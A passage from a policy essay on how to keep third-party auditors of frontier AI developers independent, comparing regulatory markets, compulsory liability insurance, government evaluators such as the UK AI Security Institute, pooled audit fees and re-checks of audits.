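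Becerra has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That would cover the fourth premise and part of the fifth. His list leaves open who would choose or pay the verifiers. A law that required audits but let developers choose and pay their auditors would make the market much larger without making the auditors any more independent.

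### Regulators that compete for clients

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets". The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which. Supporters argue that private regulators understand the technology better than a government agency, and that competition makes them keep their methods up to date.

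Versions of the idea have spread quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of these IVOs would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

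Hadfield's design stops developers from writing their own standards, but it makes regulators compete for the business of the companies they regulate. Competition can reward a regulator for being cheaper, faster or more skilled, but it can also reward leniency. The government is supposed to prevent leniency by holding regulators to the outcomes it set. That could work for factory emissions, because pollution would soon be worse under a lenient regulator. But when disasters are rare, a lenient regulator's record may look as good as the others' for decades. The government would then have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

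### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers' essay points out that developers would select and pay their IVOs under most of these schemes. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has their own capital at stake.

Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of insurance. An insurer that puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year expects to pay out $1 million a year, and sets its premium a little higher. If the true chance is 1%, the expected payout is $10 million a year, and the insurer will lose money in the long run. It therefore has a good reason to estimate the risk accurately and to demand better safeguards before it offers a policy, whereas an auditor collects the same fee whether the estimate is right or wrong.

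Insurance also means the government doesn't have to set an acceptable probability of disaster, because riskier developers pay more. But it still has to decide how much cover to require. If it requires $1 billion and a disaster causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer pays only 1% of the total. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of that disaster by half a percentage point would save the public $500 million a year on average. It would save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

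An insurer may also underprice rare risks for years without noticing. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in a decade, and a manager who wins clients with cheap policies could collect ten annual bonuses in that time. Banks had a similar problem when they paid loan officers for the volume of loans they made.

Before an accident, the insurer wants to know what could go wrong, but afterwards it saves money by arguing that the AI model didn't cause the harm or that the policy excludes it. It may also be reluctant to publish anything that would help victims claim. Compulsory insurance therefore seems most useful for moderate harms that happen often enough to price, such as an AI agent damaging a customer's computer systems. For the largest disasters, it could only supplement audits.

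### Government evaluators

A public evaluator does not need fees from the developers it assesses. The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its staff can report that a model is dangerous without worrying that the developer will hire someone else. They still have to worry about access, because British law does not require developers to let them test a model before release.

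The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. Britain's farm ministry had a similar conflict of interest during the BSE crisis. Ministers can influence such a body without changing its findings. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute and concentrated its work on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. This was a legitimate policy choice, announced in public, but it shows how easily a government can change which questions its own assessors ask.

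A government evaluator could be more independent if a law fixed its budget for several years, protected its director from dismissal and let it publish without a minister's approval. Like EFSA, it would still struggle to find experts without ties to industry, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand the models and usually pay them far more than a government can.

### Who runs the pool and who re-checks the audits

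Pooled fees stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor, but auditors then depend on whoever runs the pool. If an industry association runs it, the developers as a group are choosing their auditors again, while a state-run pool gives auditors a reason to please the state. Developers can also act together to put pressure on the whole pool. In the five-developer example, two companies would take 40% of the money with them if they moved out of the state's reach, and threatening to do so might persuade legislators to reduce the charge.

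Re-checks by a second auditor address a different problem, the first auditor's confidence that nobody will look closely. California has already made such re-checks easier. From 2029, auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A second team could then repeat the original tests if the developer also keeps the checkpoint that was tested.

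In a market with four auditors, however, the re-checker would usually be one of the other three. A firm that exposes a rival's mistakes one year may have its own work checked by that rival the next, so both would benefit from checking less thoroughly. A firm might instead exaggerate small faults to take a competitor's business. The colleges that did the re-checks in Gujarat were not competing for the audits, and a public evaluator could do the re-checks for AI audits.

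Gujarat could afford to re-check only a fifth of the readings, but there are few enough AI developers that a public evaluator could re-check every audit. If a re-check costs $2 million, re-checking all five audits would cost $10 million a year, a fifth of what the audits cost. If re-checks expose half of all false reports, the risk of being caught would still be too low to deter a firm that would lose its only client by telling the truth, but more than enough to deter one whose client cannot dismiss it.
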